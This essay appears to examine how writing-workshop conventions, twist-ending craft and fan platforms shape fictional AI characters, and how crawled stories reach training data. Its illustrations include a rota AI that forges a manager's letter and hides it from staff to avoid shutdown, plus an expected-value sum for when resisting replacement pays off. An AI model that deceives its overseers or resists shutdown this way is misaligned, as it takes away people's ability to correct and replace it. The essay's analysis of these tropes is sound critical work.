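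Suppose the author applies these conventions to a rota AI that wants to stay. The AI has known about Friday for weeks, and it knows when Mr Osei is on holiday and which nurses owe each other a favour. An intelligent character with those advantages would start early instead of waiting until Thursday to refuse, and it would keep its plan secret so that nobody could stop it. The author ends up with a scheming AI after intending only to write a clever one.

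Clever heroes make this worse. The discussion with the maxim about villains also includes a "First Law of Fanfiction", under which any change that strengthens the heroes must make their challenges harder: "You can't make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star." If Bridget is quick enough to notice the gaps in the rota, the AI has to hide them better.

But the rules also discourage some familiar villains. In the blogger's version, a conflict between two goods is better than one between good and evil, and reasonable opponents can have different information. Bridget and the AI could both want the patients safe and disagree because only the AI has seen next week's sick calls. A reader quoted in *How to Write Deep Characters* praised Yudkowsky's novel because each character makes decisions based only on what that character knows. Revenge is also hard to justify under these rules, since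 the avenger usually loses something and gains nothing.

The blogger objects that planning well takes food, time and a calm mind, which people often lack, and that a story becomes a predictable game when every character always plans well. An author can therefore let a tired nurse plan badly. But the rota AI is never tired or hungry, so the author may feel obliged to make it the best schemer in the book.

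AIs in rational fiction may scheme more than AIs in other fiction, but this is a guess. Even if a count confirmed it, that would not show that writing advice is the cause. Many of the genre's early supporters came from LessWrong, where people regularly discuss the dangers of AI, and an author who expects real AIs to scheme could write about one without any such advice.

### Drama or forecast

In *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Hermann (2021) argues that people shouldn't read AI characters who disobey or take revenge as predictions, because science fiction tells human dramas to a human audience. Writers start with the wish to tell a dramatic story, and the story then requires a certain kind of AI, usually one that resembles a person or has enormous power. An AI makes a perfect antagonist, victim or hero because the author can adjust it to whatever the plot needs. Hermann writes mainly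 about successful films, but an amateur writing a thousand-word story has at least as much reason to fit the AI to the plot.

A fictional AI can often be read as standing for something else. HAL can represent organisations that can't admit their flaws and blame human error. VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot* that seizes control of humanity for humanity's own good, can be read as a criticism of sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which VIKI reinterprets, were a plot device, and they produce plots because they don't work. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a film about a man who overcomes his prejudice against household robots is about how people treat underprivileged people, and has nothing to teach about robots.

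An easy test for this kind of story is to replace the AI with a human. If a clerk had written the eleven warnings and taken the blame, hardly a sentence about the revenge on Mr Osei would have to change, which suggests that the story is about a bad manager.

Hermann thinks literal readings of AI fiction do harm, because people who worry about machines with a will of their own may overlook the software that companies and governments already use to score, nudge and watch them, and may forget that somebody chose to build it that way. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and treats the idea that AI threatens human existence as fiction that has become myth. Part of Hermann's case is dated, since she contrasts HAL with AlphaGo, which could only play Go, and developers now build systems that pursue a task through many steps. Her account of why dramas need such characters doesn't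 depend on that contrast.

The reply to Hermann is that some of these plots would make sense even if nobody had ever written a drama. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself unless its designers prevent this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Neither argument assumes that the machine is angry or afraid. If the rota AI's goal is to keep night shifts staffed, it can't staff Saturday's shift if it is switched off on Friday, so staying on is a means to its goal.

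The strength of that reason depends on details an author can work out. Suppose the AI fills 97 of every 100 night shifts and expects the new system to fill 90. Staying on would fill seven more. If an attempt to stay has a one in ten chance of working, the expected gain is 0.7 of a shift. If a failed attempt would cause enough confusion to lose one shift, the expected loss is 0.9, so the AI should accept replacement. It should also accept replacement if the new system is just as good, or if part of what it wants is for the hospital to be able to replace it. If the odds are better and none of those conditions applies, an author who writes the locked server room is reasoning soundly about a badly designed machine.

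The argument doesn't explain revenge, because leaving Mr Osei alone with his chest pains doesn't help the AI fill shifts. Threatening to do so beforehand might help the AI avoid being shut down, and carrying out a threat might make later ones more believable, but an AI that only wants to avenge an old injury is behaving like a human character in a play. Hermann's explanation fits that plot better. The argument is stronger for a machine that resists shutdown because shutdown would defeat its purpose, although a logical plot is still not evidence of how often real systems would behave that way.

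### Wanting something else

*AI in Fiction* (Watt, 2025) describes a writing school's workshop that warned authors about a false choice between AIs that are subservient or hostile and AIs that save humanity. The workshop also told them to ask why they were making the AI human. Several well-known characters are neither subservient, hostile, nor saviors of humanity, and still satisfy the agency rule.

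Murderbot, the narrator of Martha Wells's series that begins with *All Systems Red* (2017), is a security unit, part machine and part flesh, that a company rents out to a survey team. It has secretly disabled the device that makes it obey. Murderbot wants to be left alone to watch serials, whereas a robot in the older pattern would now turn on its masters. It keeps doing its job, at first because stopping would give it away and later because it cares about the team. The main obstacle in the first book is a rival corporation willing to kill surveyors, and another is Murderbot's horror of being looked at and talked to.

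The narrator of Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) is an AI that became conscious inside a search engine. It wants to do good and to be given cat pictures. It picks out a few unhappy people and tries to improve their lives by changing what they see online, steering one towards treatment for depression and a better job. The AI has plans and a great deal of power, but people don't always do what would obviously help them, and it gets frustrated, as a person would when a friend ignores good advice.

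In Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), Mosscap is a robot whose ancestors gained awareness in the factories centuries ago and asked to leave, and the humans agreed. Mosscap comes back to ask what people need, and travels with Dex, a monk who serves tea and can't say what is missing from their own comfortable life. The obstacle is that Mosscap's question may have no answer, or a different one for each person. Chambers's robots refuse to work, as Čapek's do, but they have no reason to take revenge because their owners accept the refusal.

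All three stories won Hugo Awards, which science fiction fans vote on, so the readers that genre workshop members write for don't require an AI with agency to turn on people. But the writers are professionals, and two of the stories are longer than anything most critique groups read in one sitting. Kritzer's is the most useful example for an amateur because it is a short story with an AI at its centre.

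A story about an AI that wants only to help can still make other machines hostile. Hamilton and Piper (2025), in *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children’s Literature*, discuss Roz, the heroine of Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot*, who wakes on an island with no humans. She has to survive there, raises a gosling and decides that perhaps she is "simply meant to help others". The robots that arrive later are aggressive and single-minded, and Brown has them destroyed without giving them the chance to change that Roz had.

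Murderbot and Kritzer's narrator also differ from Mosscap in keeping secrets from humans. Murderbot hides its freedom from the company and, for a while, from the people it protects. Kritzer's narrator reads private lives and rearranges what people see without telling them. Neither means any harm, and both stories get much of their comedy and suspense from what the humans don't know.

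## Twist endings and planted clues: why fictional AIs deceive

Readers of those two stories know what the machine is hiding and can watch the humans miss it. In a story with a twist ending, the author hides the secret from readers too, holding it back until near the end and planting details that fit both the story readers think they are reading and the true one. Writing sites sometimes ask for this explicitly. An amateur wrote *Humanize This*, on Reedsy, for the prompt "Hide something from your reader until the end of your story". It opens with a professor's AI accusing a student of letting a machine write his paper.

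Readers also mustn't notice that anything is missing. *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models* (Bissell, Paulin and Piper, 2025) takes this condition from a 1980 psychological theory. Readers who notice a gap are curious about it, but a disclosure surprises them only if they didn't know that something was being withheld.

When a story stays close to one character, the easiest way to keep a fact from the reader is to keep it from that character. Another character then has to hide it, often by lying. If the only characters are a nurse and a computer, the computer will probably be the one hiding it.

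### A card for the computer

Suppose a critic writes on the ward story, "Nicely done, but I knew how it would end by the second line. Could you surprise us?" The author tries again:

> On Tuesday the rota AI offered to answer the ward phone, so the nurses could get on. On Wednesday it found Mr Osei the long weekend he had wanted since March. On Thursday it told Bridget not to bother with the handover forms, because it had done them. She bought it a card, felt silly, and stood the card by the screen. At ten to midnight on Friday her own phone rang. "I've been trying your ward since Tuesday," said the man from the new system. "Did Mr Osei really cancel?"

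The critic didn't mention lying, but the AI has now forged a letter from its manager. Three of its actions looked like favours until the last line. It took over the phone so that nobody could check the letter, sent Mr Osei away so that nobody could ask him, and kept Bridget from the forms because no handover was coming.

A human forger would be harder to write. If Mr Osei's deputy had sent the letter, readers would expect a glance or a hesitation somewhere in the week, and might feel cheated if there were none. The rota AI has no face, and Bridget sees only what it puts on a screen, so the author can leave out its thoughts without seeming to hide them.

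An AI character's job as an assistant also helps to hide its deception. People expect an assistant to be helpful, so its favours don't raise suspicion, even though an AI with a hidden plan would do the same ones. In *The Tender Algorithm*, an amateur story on Reedsy about a hospice robot, the designers have given the robot forty-two facial expressions to communicate care. The narrator adds, "It was very good at communicating care," which could describe either a kind robot or a fraud.

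A writer can also hide that the speaker is a machine, because readers can't see who is talking. In Garcia (2017), a story for the website 365tomorrows, a lonely voice pleads with a silent crew to be heard. Bodies lie slumped over the tables and huddled in the bunks. Air rushes back into the ship, and the voice asks whether they can all be friends again. Readers then learn that the voice belongs to the ship's computer. The author hides the speaker's identity from readers, but the computer deceives no one in the story, because the crew is dead.

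### Odds of 64 to 19

Some invented numbers show how the clues work. Suppose a reader begins the ward story thinking there is a 1 in 20 chance that the AI is lying, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that an honest rota AI would offer to answer the phone in one week out of ten, and a lying one in four weeks out of ten. The offer is four times as likely if the AI is lying, so the reader should multiply the odds by four, to 4 to 19. If the long weekend and the forms are each four times as likely as well, the odds rise to 16 to 19 and then to 64 to 19. The reader's suspicion should go from 5% to 17%, then 46%, then 77%.

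This multiplication works only if the clues are independent. Whether the AI is honest or lying, doing one of these favours must not make it more likely to do the others. If all three could have happened because the AI had little to do that week, they are weaker evidence.

A reader who did the sum would be fairly sure by Thursday, and the phone call would hardly surprise her. The twist depends on readers not doing it. Each favour has an obvious innocent reason, and nothing prompts readers to ask whether the AI tells the truth until the man rings. They then look back over the week and find the evidence. The ending surprises them because they never revised their initial estimate of 5 per cent, but they find it credible because the clues justified an estimate of 77 per cent.

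With no clues, the lie remains a 1-in-20 event that the author simply announces. With five clues of the same strength, the odds of a lie would be 1,024 to 19, a probability of about 98 per cent, and someone in the workshop would guess the twist.

Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, describes the same double effect without numbers. She attributes part of the reason fiction is so hard for language models to write to what she calls narrative causation, which requires events to feel surprising when they happen and inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already shown Wickham being evasive. Elkins adds that a disclosure can change the importance of earlier details without changing their wording. In a mystery, for example, the murder turns an earlier dinner party into a record of who had access and a motive.

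"Inevitable" is stronger than the sum supports. At 77 per cent, there is still almost one chance in four that the AI was just being kind, and part of the feeling of inevitability may come from already knowing the answer. Elkins's account also covers a real change in character, which a twist doesn't need. Darcy improves, and the reader has to believe it. The rota AI is lying on both Tuesday and Friday, so the author only has to change what the reader knows, which is much less work for a beginner with a page to fill.

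Bissell and colleagues tested some of this on amateur writing. They took 30 mysteries from Reedsy, cut each one just before the solution, and had language models write three new endings for each, giving 120 endings including the originals. Four students with experience of literary studies rated every ending on five-point scales and chose the most surprising one for each story. With the other ratings held equal, an ending's odds of being chosen fell by 39% for each extra point for predictability and rose by 33% for each extra point for how well the whole story made sense afterwards. The students therefore tended to be more surprised by endings that were hard to foresee but made sense in hindsight, as the sum would suggest.

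The students also found bad news more surprising. Each step towards a happier outcome for the protagonist multiplied an ending's odds of being chosen as the most surprising by 0.77, so the happiest endings had little more than a third of the odds of the grimmest. If other readers share this tendency, an author who wants to surprise them has a reason to make the AI's secret nasty. There were only four students, though, and the ending they found most surprising may not have been the one they liked best. Not every winning ending needed a villain. In one story, the protagonist finds a crumpled letter addressed to them, which they turn out to have written and thrown away years before.

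### Turning points in 30,000 stories

A much larger study bears on whether twists make stories successful, though it may not settle the question. *Narrative reversals and story success* (Knight, Rocklage and Bart, 2024) analysed 3,713 films, 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels and 1,133 appeals from the fundraising site GoFundMe. The researchers used a word list that scores "disaster" at −3.1 and "happy" at 2.7, averaged the scores over a window that moved through each text, and counted a reversal wherever the trend switched between rising and falling. The average film had about 14 reversals. The researchers compared the number and size of the reversals with viewers' ratings, downloads of the novels, and whether the appeals reached their targets.

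Stories with more reversals did better in all four groups, and so did stories with larger ones. Films with the most reversals had a predicted rating about 1.4 stars higher than those with the fewest, and for television episodes the predicted difference was 0.35 stars. Novels with the most reversals had about 110 per cent more downloads than those with the fewest, and the appeals' chance of success was 39 percentage points higher. These figures compare extremes, and the number and size of reversals alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in film ratings.

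A reversal here means a change in the mood of the words. The last line of the ward story reveals a forgery without using any gloomy words, so the method might miss that twist, but it would count a quarrel and a reconciliation that surprised nobody. Knight and colleagues also checked whether the final reversal had a special effect and found none. Their results support frequent changes of fortune, but not saving one big change for the end.

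The results are correlations, and they apply to amateur fiction only by analogy. The films and episodes were professional productions, and most of the novels were by authors born between 1800 and 1920. The fundraising appeals were the only amateur texts. The researchers left out appeals under 1,000 words and averaged the rest over 500-word stretches, so the method would be almost useless on a 600-word story.

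Knight, who also writes novels, has applied the finding to one of them. He told the Rotman School of Management that while working on a chapter with a big reveal, he realised the reveal might have more impact if the character had more good moments first. In the ward story, this would mean more favours and perhaps a second card. An author who takes this approach will make the AI kinder in every draft to set up the betrayal.

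### The switch by the door

Writers keep clues small on purpose, but other planted details are large enough for everyone to notice. Anton Chekhov gave advice about these in 1889, when he wrote that nobody should put a loaded rifle on stage without meaning to fire it. He meant that writers should cut whatever has no use. Writers now also use "Chekhov's gun" for any early detail that turns out to matter later.

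If a story's first paragraph puts a red off switch beside the rota AI's screen, readers will wait for somebody to reach for it. When Mr Osei does, the AI can let him or stop him. If it lets him, the switch has served its purpose in one sentence, and a writing workshop that likes rising stakes may find that flat.

A secret creates the same expectation. If Bridget tells the AI that she once gave a patient the wrong dose and hid the mistake, readers will expect it to come out. Nobody else knows, so unless Bridget confesses, the AI has to give her away. Some of the scenarios researchers use to test AI models also contain planted secrets like this.

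The rule leaves an author some freedom. The AI could press the switch itself when it sees that the new system is better, or Bridget could confess because the AI persuades her to. The author could also leave the switch unused, as Chekhov left two loaded firearms unfired in *The Cherry Orchard*. Elkins recalls a barometer in Flaubert that has no effect on the plot and, in Roland Barthes's reading, is there to make the room seem real. The switch could serve the same purpose, since a ward with computers would have switches.

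In *Once There Was a Crew* (Lipman, 2020), another very short story, two officers on a spaceship want each other but regulations forbid a relationship, and each has confided in the ship's computer. The computer never uses what it knows. The secret shows only how much the crew trusted the computer, which matters because the computer later breaks down and kills them all.

The Lexicon for science fiction workshops warns of a problem with Chekhov's rule that Shiner and Sterling call "Squid on the Mantelpiece". The devices in science fiction are often so overwhelming that an ordinary plot collapses around them. They observe that it is hard to make much of Dad's overdraft while a giant kraken is levelling the city. The version of the ward story in which the AI holds four hundred hospitals to ransom has this problem, because no reader will still be thinking about Bridget's son and his exams. A critic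 who knew the term could ask for a smaller crime that fits the ward, such as the forged letter, but the AI would still be a criminal.

### What editors were tired of

Workshops have also complained about twists for decades. The Lexicon's name for the worst sort is "The Jar of Tang", after a story whose heroes live in an orange desert behind a glass barrier and turn out to be microbes in a jar of powdered drink. The author has contrived the whole story just to cry "Fooled you!" The entry also gives the example "For you see, I am a dog!", and a group could easily make the same complaint about a narrator who turns out to be a toaster. When the author has a serious purpose, Shiner and Sterling allow such a story the more dignified name of "Concealed Environment".

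The magazine Strange Horizons once published a list of 51 kinds of story that its editors saw too often. They last updated it in March 2012, and the magazine keeps it online as a curiosity, with a note that it isn't a prescription. Surprise endings have one of the longest entries, with ten varieties. In one, the author leads readers to take the characters for humans, although anybody present could see that they weren't. In another, the author holds back something equally obvious until the end. The editors say they like unexpected endings that follow naturally from what the characters do, but find most twists easy to predict.

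The list mentions AI mainly in two entries. One is about an AI that gets loose on the internet when the author has no clear idea what that means. The other is about an alien, robot or AI that comments on the odd habits of humans, supposedly to comic effect. Neither is about an AI that lies or kills, and the entry on revenge doesn't mention machines. The editors kept a separate list for horror, which may include murderous computers. Still, a writer who checked a story against the main list would learn to avoid tricks and vagueness but could keep the treacherous AI.

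Predictability is a bigger problem for that AI than disapproval. Suppose a reader has met so many lying computers that she starts the ward story at even odds. After the first clue, the odds are 4 to 1 and she is 80 per cent sure. By the third they are 64 to 1. The author can no longer surprise her with a lie, but could surprise her with an honest AI:

> Bridget's name had disappeared from Friday night's rota. "Who took me off?" she typed. "I promised not to tell you," the rota AI wrote. "You aren't in trouble." On Thursday the staff room went quiet when she walked in. On Friday she came in to confront somebody and found eleven nurses round a cake, four of whom should have been asleep. She had forgotten that it was thirty years to the day since she'd started.

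This has everything a twist needs, and the AI never lies. But it tells Bridget that it is keeping something from her, so readers know something is missing and will be more curious than surprised. The news is also good, and the students in the Reedsy study tended to find good news less surprising.

*Going Home* by Messler, a doctor's entry for a 2025 writing contest, comes closer to shocking the reader without having the AI lie. A hospital patient wants to go back to Chicago and thinks her children would never allow it. She disappears from her room, and a driverless car takes her away. When someone asks the AI on the wall where she went, it replies that she said she wanted to go home, so it sent her there. The AI answers truthfully as soon as anyone asks, but it is not a model of good behaviour, because it discharged a patient without telling the staff.

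### Six hundred words

Editors of very short fiction make the same complaint about twists. One at the magazine Litro puts cheap, jokey twist endings first in a list of clichés that can get a story rejected, but concedes that very short fiction often works like a joke, presenting the world one way and then showing that it is otherwise. Flash Fiction Online's *What We're Looking For and Not* asks for work of 500 to 1,000 words that is "new, surprising, clever, or beautiful". It also lists optimistic stories among the things its editors love, so a surprise there needn't be grim.

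365tomorrows has published a story a day since 2005. It takes unpaid submissions of up to 600 words, which is too short for most characters to change convincingly. A twist lets the author tell a second story by adding one sentence that changes the meaning of the 590 words before it. The site's founding member, Kathy Kachelries, wants every word to be essential. This is the strictest form of Chekhov's rule, and in a twist story it makes nearly every detail a clue. A reader who finishes in two or three minutes also has little time to suspect the twist.

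Lyon, in *Can't Win If You Don't Play*, fits a complete fraud into this space. Josie wins at a casino machine while her companion Larry rubs her shoulders and taps the machine, and a spark flares from his fingertip. Over dinner she looks at newer companion models online, which reveals that Larry is a robot. Then the restaurant finds that her winning ticket is fake, and guards take her away. Under a recent law, robots go free if their owners are convicted of a crime. The spark could have been static, and Larry's attentiveness could have been affection. Lyon also gives Larry a want, an obstacle and a plan, so the story would please a workshop that values agency as well as one that likes surprises.

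Overwood's *The Curious Case Of Mr Smith* uses a twist ending and planted clues without a deceiver. A nervous man tells his doctor that his ears ache and his heart has stopped beating. His record lists his age as six. She looks into his ear and finds a blinking red light and a code that identifies him as an android belonging to the US government. Mr Smith has hidden nothing, because he doesn't know he is an android, and he is the one in trouble.

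These stories come from an archive of thousands, so they show what the form permits but not which kind of machine is usual. In the comments under two of them, some readers recognised a type. One greeted Garcia's lonely computer with "Ah, the tantrum phase", and another sighed at yet another petulant AI. Lipman gives up the surprise in the first paragraph, where the computer says that it betrayed its crew. One commenter was annoyed at first that the title gave the story away and expected a rehash of *2001*, but then reread it twice to find the nuances and called it a great story.

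## How websites and their readers strengthen or weaken these conventions

A workshop can only advise an author, but a website's moderators can refuse a story, and its readers' votes, comments and searches affect how many other people see it. The same draft about the rota AI could do badly on one site and well on another.

### Horror that has to be believed

The Reddit forum r/nosleep has more than 18 million members, and its main rule is that everyone must treat the stories there as true, even if they aren't. Stories must be believable, authors write them in the first person, and commenters must pretend that the events happened.

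This makes some villains awkward. If an AI had held four hundred hospitals to ransom, it would have been on the news, so readers would struggle to keep up the pretence. The narrator also has to be alive to post, and will seldom know what the machine is thinking. Bridget might write:

> I'm a nurse and I work nights, so I don't scare easily. My mum ran this ward before me. Three weeks ago the rota computer started reading out the shifts in her voice. I told my manager and he said he'd look into it. This morning he rang to say it hasn't got a speaker.

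The AI hasn't hurt anyone, and the story doesn't explain what it wants. A workshop might call that "fuzz", but explaining it would probably make this story less frightening. The forum's rule therefore weakens the demand for a motive while keeping the AI sinister.

Bridget's computer is frightening because it is almost a person, which is common in horror of this kind. *Decomposing the Fundamentals of Creepy Stories* (Goel, Dharmala and colleagues, 2022) compares word frequencies in 123,000 Reddit stories, some from horror forums and some from forums where people confess or describe their own blunders. "Skinwalkers" was 130 times as frequent in the horror stories as in the others, and "scarecrows" 108 times. In general, nouns closer in meaning to "human" were more typical of horror. The pattern reminded the researchers of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at things that look nearly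 human, but they also suggest that horror writers may simply avoid dull objects such as cars. They didn't count AIs or test how readers reacted.

Rising stakes also seem to suit r/nosleep. Laura Minkkinen named her 2021 bachelor's thesis on the forum's conventions after a narrator's remark, *But of course I wouldn't be writing this if it hadn't gotten worse*. But the escalation is less regular than the remark suggests. In the 14,000 r/nosleep stories that Goel and colleagues examined, the words most typical of horror tended to cluster in the middle of a story, and expressions of fear followed many different patterns.

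The forum and its podcast reward frightening stories. According to Gizmodo Australia, readers send the most unsettling stories to the top and ignore the mediocre ones. Christine Druga, who helps run the forum, told Bloody Disgusting that publishers and producers regularly search it for stories to option. In CrimeReads' *Everything is true here, even if it’s not*, one contributor recounts selling a film option on a series in 2021 and turning the series into a first novel. The NoSleep Podcast, which grew out of the forum, pays $60 for a story of up to 1,199 words and $250 for a longer one. The higher payment gives authors a reason to write past flash length, where they have more room for trouble that doesn't come from the computer, although the podcast's editors still want the story to frighten them.

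### A premise from somebody else

On r/WritingPrompts, the author doesn't choose the premise. An automatic notice under the prompts sets a minimum of 100 words for a story, asks for civil feedback, and tells writers that "Responses don't have to fulfill every detail". A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, preserves a copy of the notice with a prompt about someone newly freed who can't understand a word their new master says. If a writer made that character an AI, the story would have a servant that does the wrong thing because it has misunderstood its orders, with no ill will on either side.

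Other prompts start every writer with a dishonest AI, such as a ship's AI that has lied to its crew for a century. Such a prompt also spoils the lie as a twist, because readers see it before they open any of the stories. A writer could use the rule about details to reveal that the AI told the truth all along and the crew's records were wrong.

The forum also rewards speed, according to one user. In *Interest in a weekly or biweekly writing prompt?*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, the user complains that the first story submitted often got the most responses. To get any criticism at all, the user rushed out sloppy work and skipped appealing prompts where other stories had already taken off. The user proposed accepting no submissions for a week or two. If the complaint is fair, the forum's writers have little time to plant clues or invent an obstacle such as a snowstorm, and good reason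 to use the most readily available opponent, which is often the AI in the prompt.

### Stories that have to continue

HFY stands for "Humanity, Fuck Yeah", a genre with its own Reddit forum, r/HFY. A separate community on Lemmy, a network of similar forums, explains that science fiction often makes humans look feeble beside aliens with better logic, strength or empathy. HFY gives humanity the exceptional qualities instead. HFY stories can also warn about the responsibility that comes with a great advantage.

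The description is about aliens, but an AI with superior logic can easily take their place. It could suit the genre as an enemy that loses to human stubbornness, or as an ally amazed that Bridget can work a double shift on two slices of toast. A kind AI that does everything better than people would be harder to include, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky wanted godlike beings kept off the human characters' playing field.

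Many HFY stories are serials, as are most novels on Royal Road, a site where authors post a chapter at a time. Readers of serials want more chapters. *More Than Peer Production* (Evans, Davis and colleagues, 2016) found that 27.6 per cent of reviews on Fanfiction.net, where long stories also come out in chapters, urged the author to keep writing.

Long serials affect these conventions differently. A secret can come out only once, so an AI whose whole purpose is a final betrayal is little use to an author with two hundred chapters to fill, and an AI that kills everybody is even less useful. A companion who can quarrel and make up with the hero lasts much longer. But an author who ends every chapter on a new danger has to keep finding bigger ones. A long serial can therefore produce either a loyal AI or a villain that keeps escaping, and it mainly discourages AIs that are interesting for only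 one scene.

### Androids who want a hug

Fan fiction archives are the best evidence that amateur writing does not in itself lead to hostile AIs. Readers founded the largest, Archive of Our Own (AO3), in 2008. According to FIRE, an American free speech organisation, AO3 requires only that posted works be fan-made and not plagiarised. Its parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, writes in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it wants to preserve "all the fanworks that we can", not only the best or most popular. AO3 (2026) reports 17 million fanworks and 10 million users.

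With so few rules, readers sort the stories for themselves. The Daily Dot points out that authors tag their work and readers can use the search function to filter out whatever they don't want to see. Stories about gentle androids and stories about murderous ones can therefore both reach readers without competing for a place on the front page.

Some of the labels describe comfort. "Fluff" is gentle and mostly free of trouble. In "hurt/comfort", one character suffers and another looks after them. A "fix-it" changes something in the original that fans couldn't bear, often a death. The ward story could have a fix-it too:

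> The hospital put the old rota computer out with the bins on Saturday. Bridget took it home on the bus with a towel round it and plugged it in by the toaster. "Who's on tonight?" it asked. "Nobody," she said. "This is my kitchen." It took a moment over that. "Then you could go to bed," it said.

A critic who wanted higher stakes would find nothing here. A reader who searched for fluff would have got what they came for.

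*Detroit: Become Human* is a 2018 video game about robot civil rights. *AO3 Detroit*, by a fan known as program-800, counted 13,933 English fan stories under the game's tag by October 2019 and 16,211 by June 2020, excluding crossovers with other fictional worlds. All three of the game's lead characters are androids, so most of the stories probably include at least one, but the counts don't show how the androids behave.

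In a report for the games site Kotaku, reproduced in Fanlore's *The Super-Fans Of Detroit*, Gita Jackson found that the keenest fans of *Detroit: Become Human* cared little for its political plot, and some disliked the game. They loved the relationship between Connor, an android detective, and Hank, his grumpy human partner. The two learn to understand each other in the game, and fans wanted to see them kiss. One fan praised a story that spends its entire first chapter on a single meeting between them after the game ends.

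Other fans make the pair a family. In fandombarf's series *Hank Anderson & His Android Sons (ft. Emotions)* (2018), Hank tries to find out why an android called Nines is upset. The summary of a story on AO3 begins, "It's snowing. Connor asks for a hug. He gets one." In another story, Connor nearly dies on duty. According to its summary, before the androids' revolution someone would simply have dumped him into a new body. Connor does have wants of his own in these stories and acts on them, as when he asks for a hug.

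These androids are affectionate but not obedient. The game's word for an android that breaks its programming is "deviant", and one fan told Jackson that part of the appeal was an older man learning to love again because of his "deviant android partner". Connor becomes lovable by escaping the control of the people who made him. A developer looking for examples of AIs that care about humans would find plenty in this fandom, but many of those AIs were also right to rebel.

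Some platforms restrict what their writers publish. FIRE reports that Wattpad, another large story site, removed *Warrior Cats* fan fiction with LGBT characters after parents complained. That case didn't involve AI characters, but a moderator who gave in to similar complaints about Connor and Hank would be removing stories in which a human and an AI love each other.

### Thousands of readers, few critics

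Fan fiction readers also comment differently from workshop members. For *Thousands of Positive Reviews* (2015), Campbell, Evans and colleagues spent nine months in online communities devoted to *Harry Potter*, *Doctor Who* and *My Little Pony*, and interviewed 28 authors aged 13 to 30. They describe "distributed mentoring", in which a writer puts together small pieces of help from many strangers rather than relying on one teacher. One stranger may know grammar and another the history of a minor character. The seven features they list include abundance, where even shallow comments give a writer direction if there are enough of them; accretion, where reviewers build on one another's remarks; and affect, the encouragement itself.

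Evans and colleagues then counted what readers actually wrote. They sampled 4,500 reviews from Fanfiction.net and sorted them by content:

| What the review contained | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Praise with no specifics, such as "Incredible" | 35.1% |
| Praise for something specific | 30.0% |
| Criticism or neutral suggestions about something specific | 16.6% |
| Both specific praise and specific criticism or suggestions | 5.4% |
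| Abuse | 1.0% |

Only 22 per cent of reviews contained anything like a workshop critique. That figure overstates how often reviewers asked for changes to a character, because it includes comments on grammar, neutral suggestions and factual corrections, such as one about who played seeker for Slytherin in Harry's first year. A request for a more dangerous android would fall within the 22 per cent, but the study did not count such requests separately.

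Most stories get little feedback. The average across the three fandoms was 26 reviews per story, but a few very popular stories raised that average, and stories in the bottom half averaged fewer than five. The researchers sampled no reviews from that half, but if critical or corrective comments are as common there as in the reviews they did sample, a typical author in the bottom half gets about one, compared with the usual 15 to 20 critiques on Critters.

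Readers who correct departures from the original can also protect an AI's character. Those who know Connor well will object if he turns cruel for no reason, whereas workshop readers have no earlier version of the rota AI to compare with the draft. This protection depends on the source, since fans of *2001* might object just as strongly to a lovable HAL.

Praise also influences what authors write. If a thousand readers love the chapter with the hug, the author has good reason to write another. Frens and colleagues note that authors develop ways of choosing the most helpful comments, so authors have some say in which advice reaches the next draft. Some seek criticism. One *Harry Potter* writer told Evans and colleagues that the usual response to a critical review was to message the reviewer and ask for details. Fan communities also pass on workshop advice. A *My Little Pony* fiction site had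 more than 7,000 user groups, whose topics included how to create a compelling antagonist.

The interviews in the two papers are probably not independent evidence, since both report 28 authors with an average age of 22.8. The counts are also a decade old, and commenting has changed since. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) reports that many writers now doubt whether a person wrote the feedback they receive. Some comments that are almost certainly AI-generated accuse writers of using AI to generate their stories, and these comments often advertise AI tools. In mid-2026 fans began a campaign to root out authors who use AI, with methods that The Verge's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI — and itself* calls questionable. A new count might show less encouragement and more suspicion, though the suspicion is about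 who wrote the story and has little to do with its plot.

### From 20 per cent to 67

A hypothetical example shows how repeated critique could make hostile AIs more common. Suppose the AI is hostile in 20 per cent of first drafts and friendly in the rest. Every draft goes through three rounds of critique, and in each round 15 per cent of the writers whose AI is still friendly make it hostile. The friendly share falls from 80 per cent to 80 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 49.1 per cent, so the AI is hostile in 50.9 per cent of the final drafts.

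Suppose readers are twice as likely to recommend a story if its AI is hostile. Counting the hostile stories double gives 101.8 against 49.1 for the rest, so hostile stories make up 67 per cent of what people read through recommendations. Their share has more than tripled, even though fewer than half the authors changed their AI and nobody set out to promote hostile ones.

Critique increases the share of hostile AIs more than recommendations do, raising it from the original 20 per cent to 51 on its own, while recommendations alone would raise it only to 33. The result also assumes that critics never talk an author out of a villain, though critics who are tired of murderous computers do. If each round of critique also made 15 per cent of the hostile AIs friendly, the share would be 40 per cent after three rounds, then 57 per cent after recommendations.

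A community that prefers comforting stories can reverse the effect. If its stories go through no critique and readers are twice as likely to recommend one with a friendly AI as one with a hostile AI, the share of hostile AIs in what they read falls from 20 per cent to 11. No study has measured these rates on any site, so the example doesn't show which of the two outcomes is closer to the truth.

### What a crawler picks up

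Recommendations affect what people read, and amateurs imitate what they read, so more than 20 per cent of the AIs in next year's first drafts might be hostile. But a language model's training data can include stories that nobody has opened, because programs called web crawlers copy pages automatically. If a crawler copied every finished story in the example, the hostile share of its collection would be 51 per cent, not 67.

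*Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes the clearest case, a copy of AO3 made by a user called nyuuzyou. The user went through the archive's ID numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and kept every public work, about 12.6 million. The dataset includes each story's full text, tags and characters. Its listed fields don't include how many people read or liked a story, so a story with no readers counts as much as a famous one. Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset after a takedown notice. The card shows 2,244 downloads in a month, but not whether anybody trained a model on the data.

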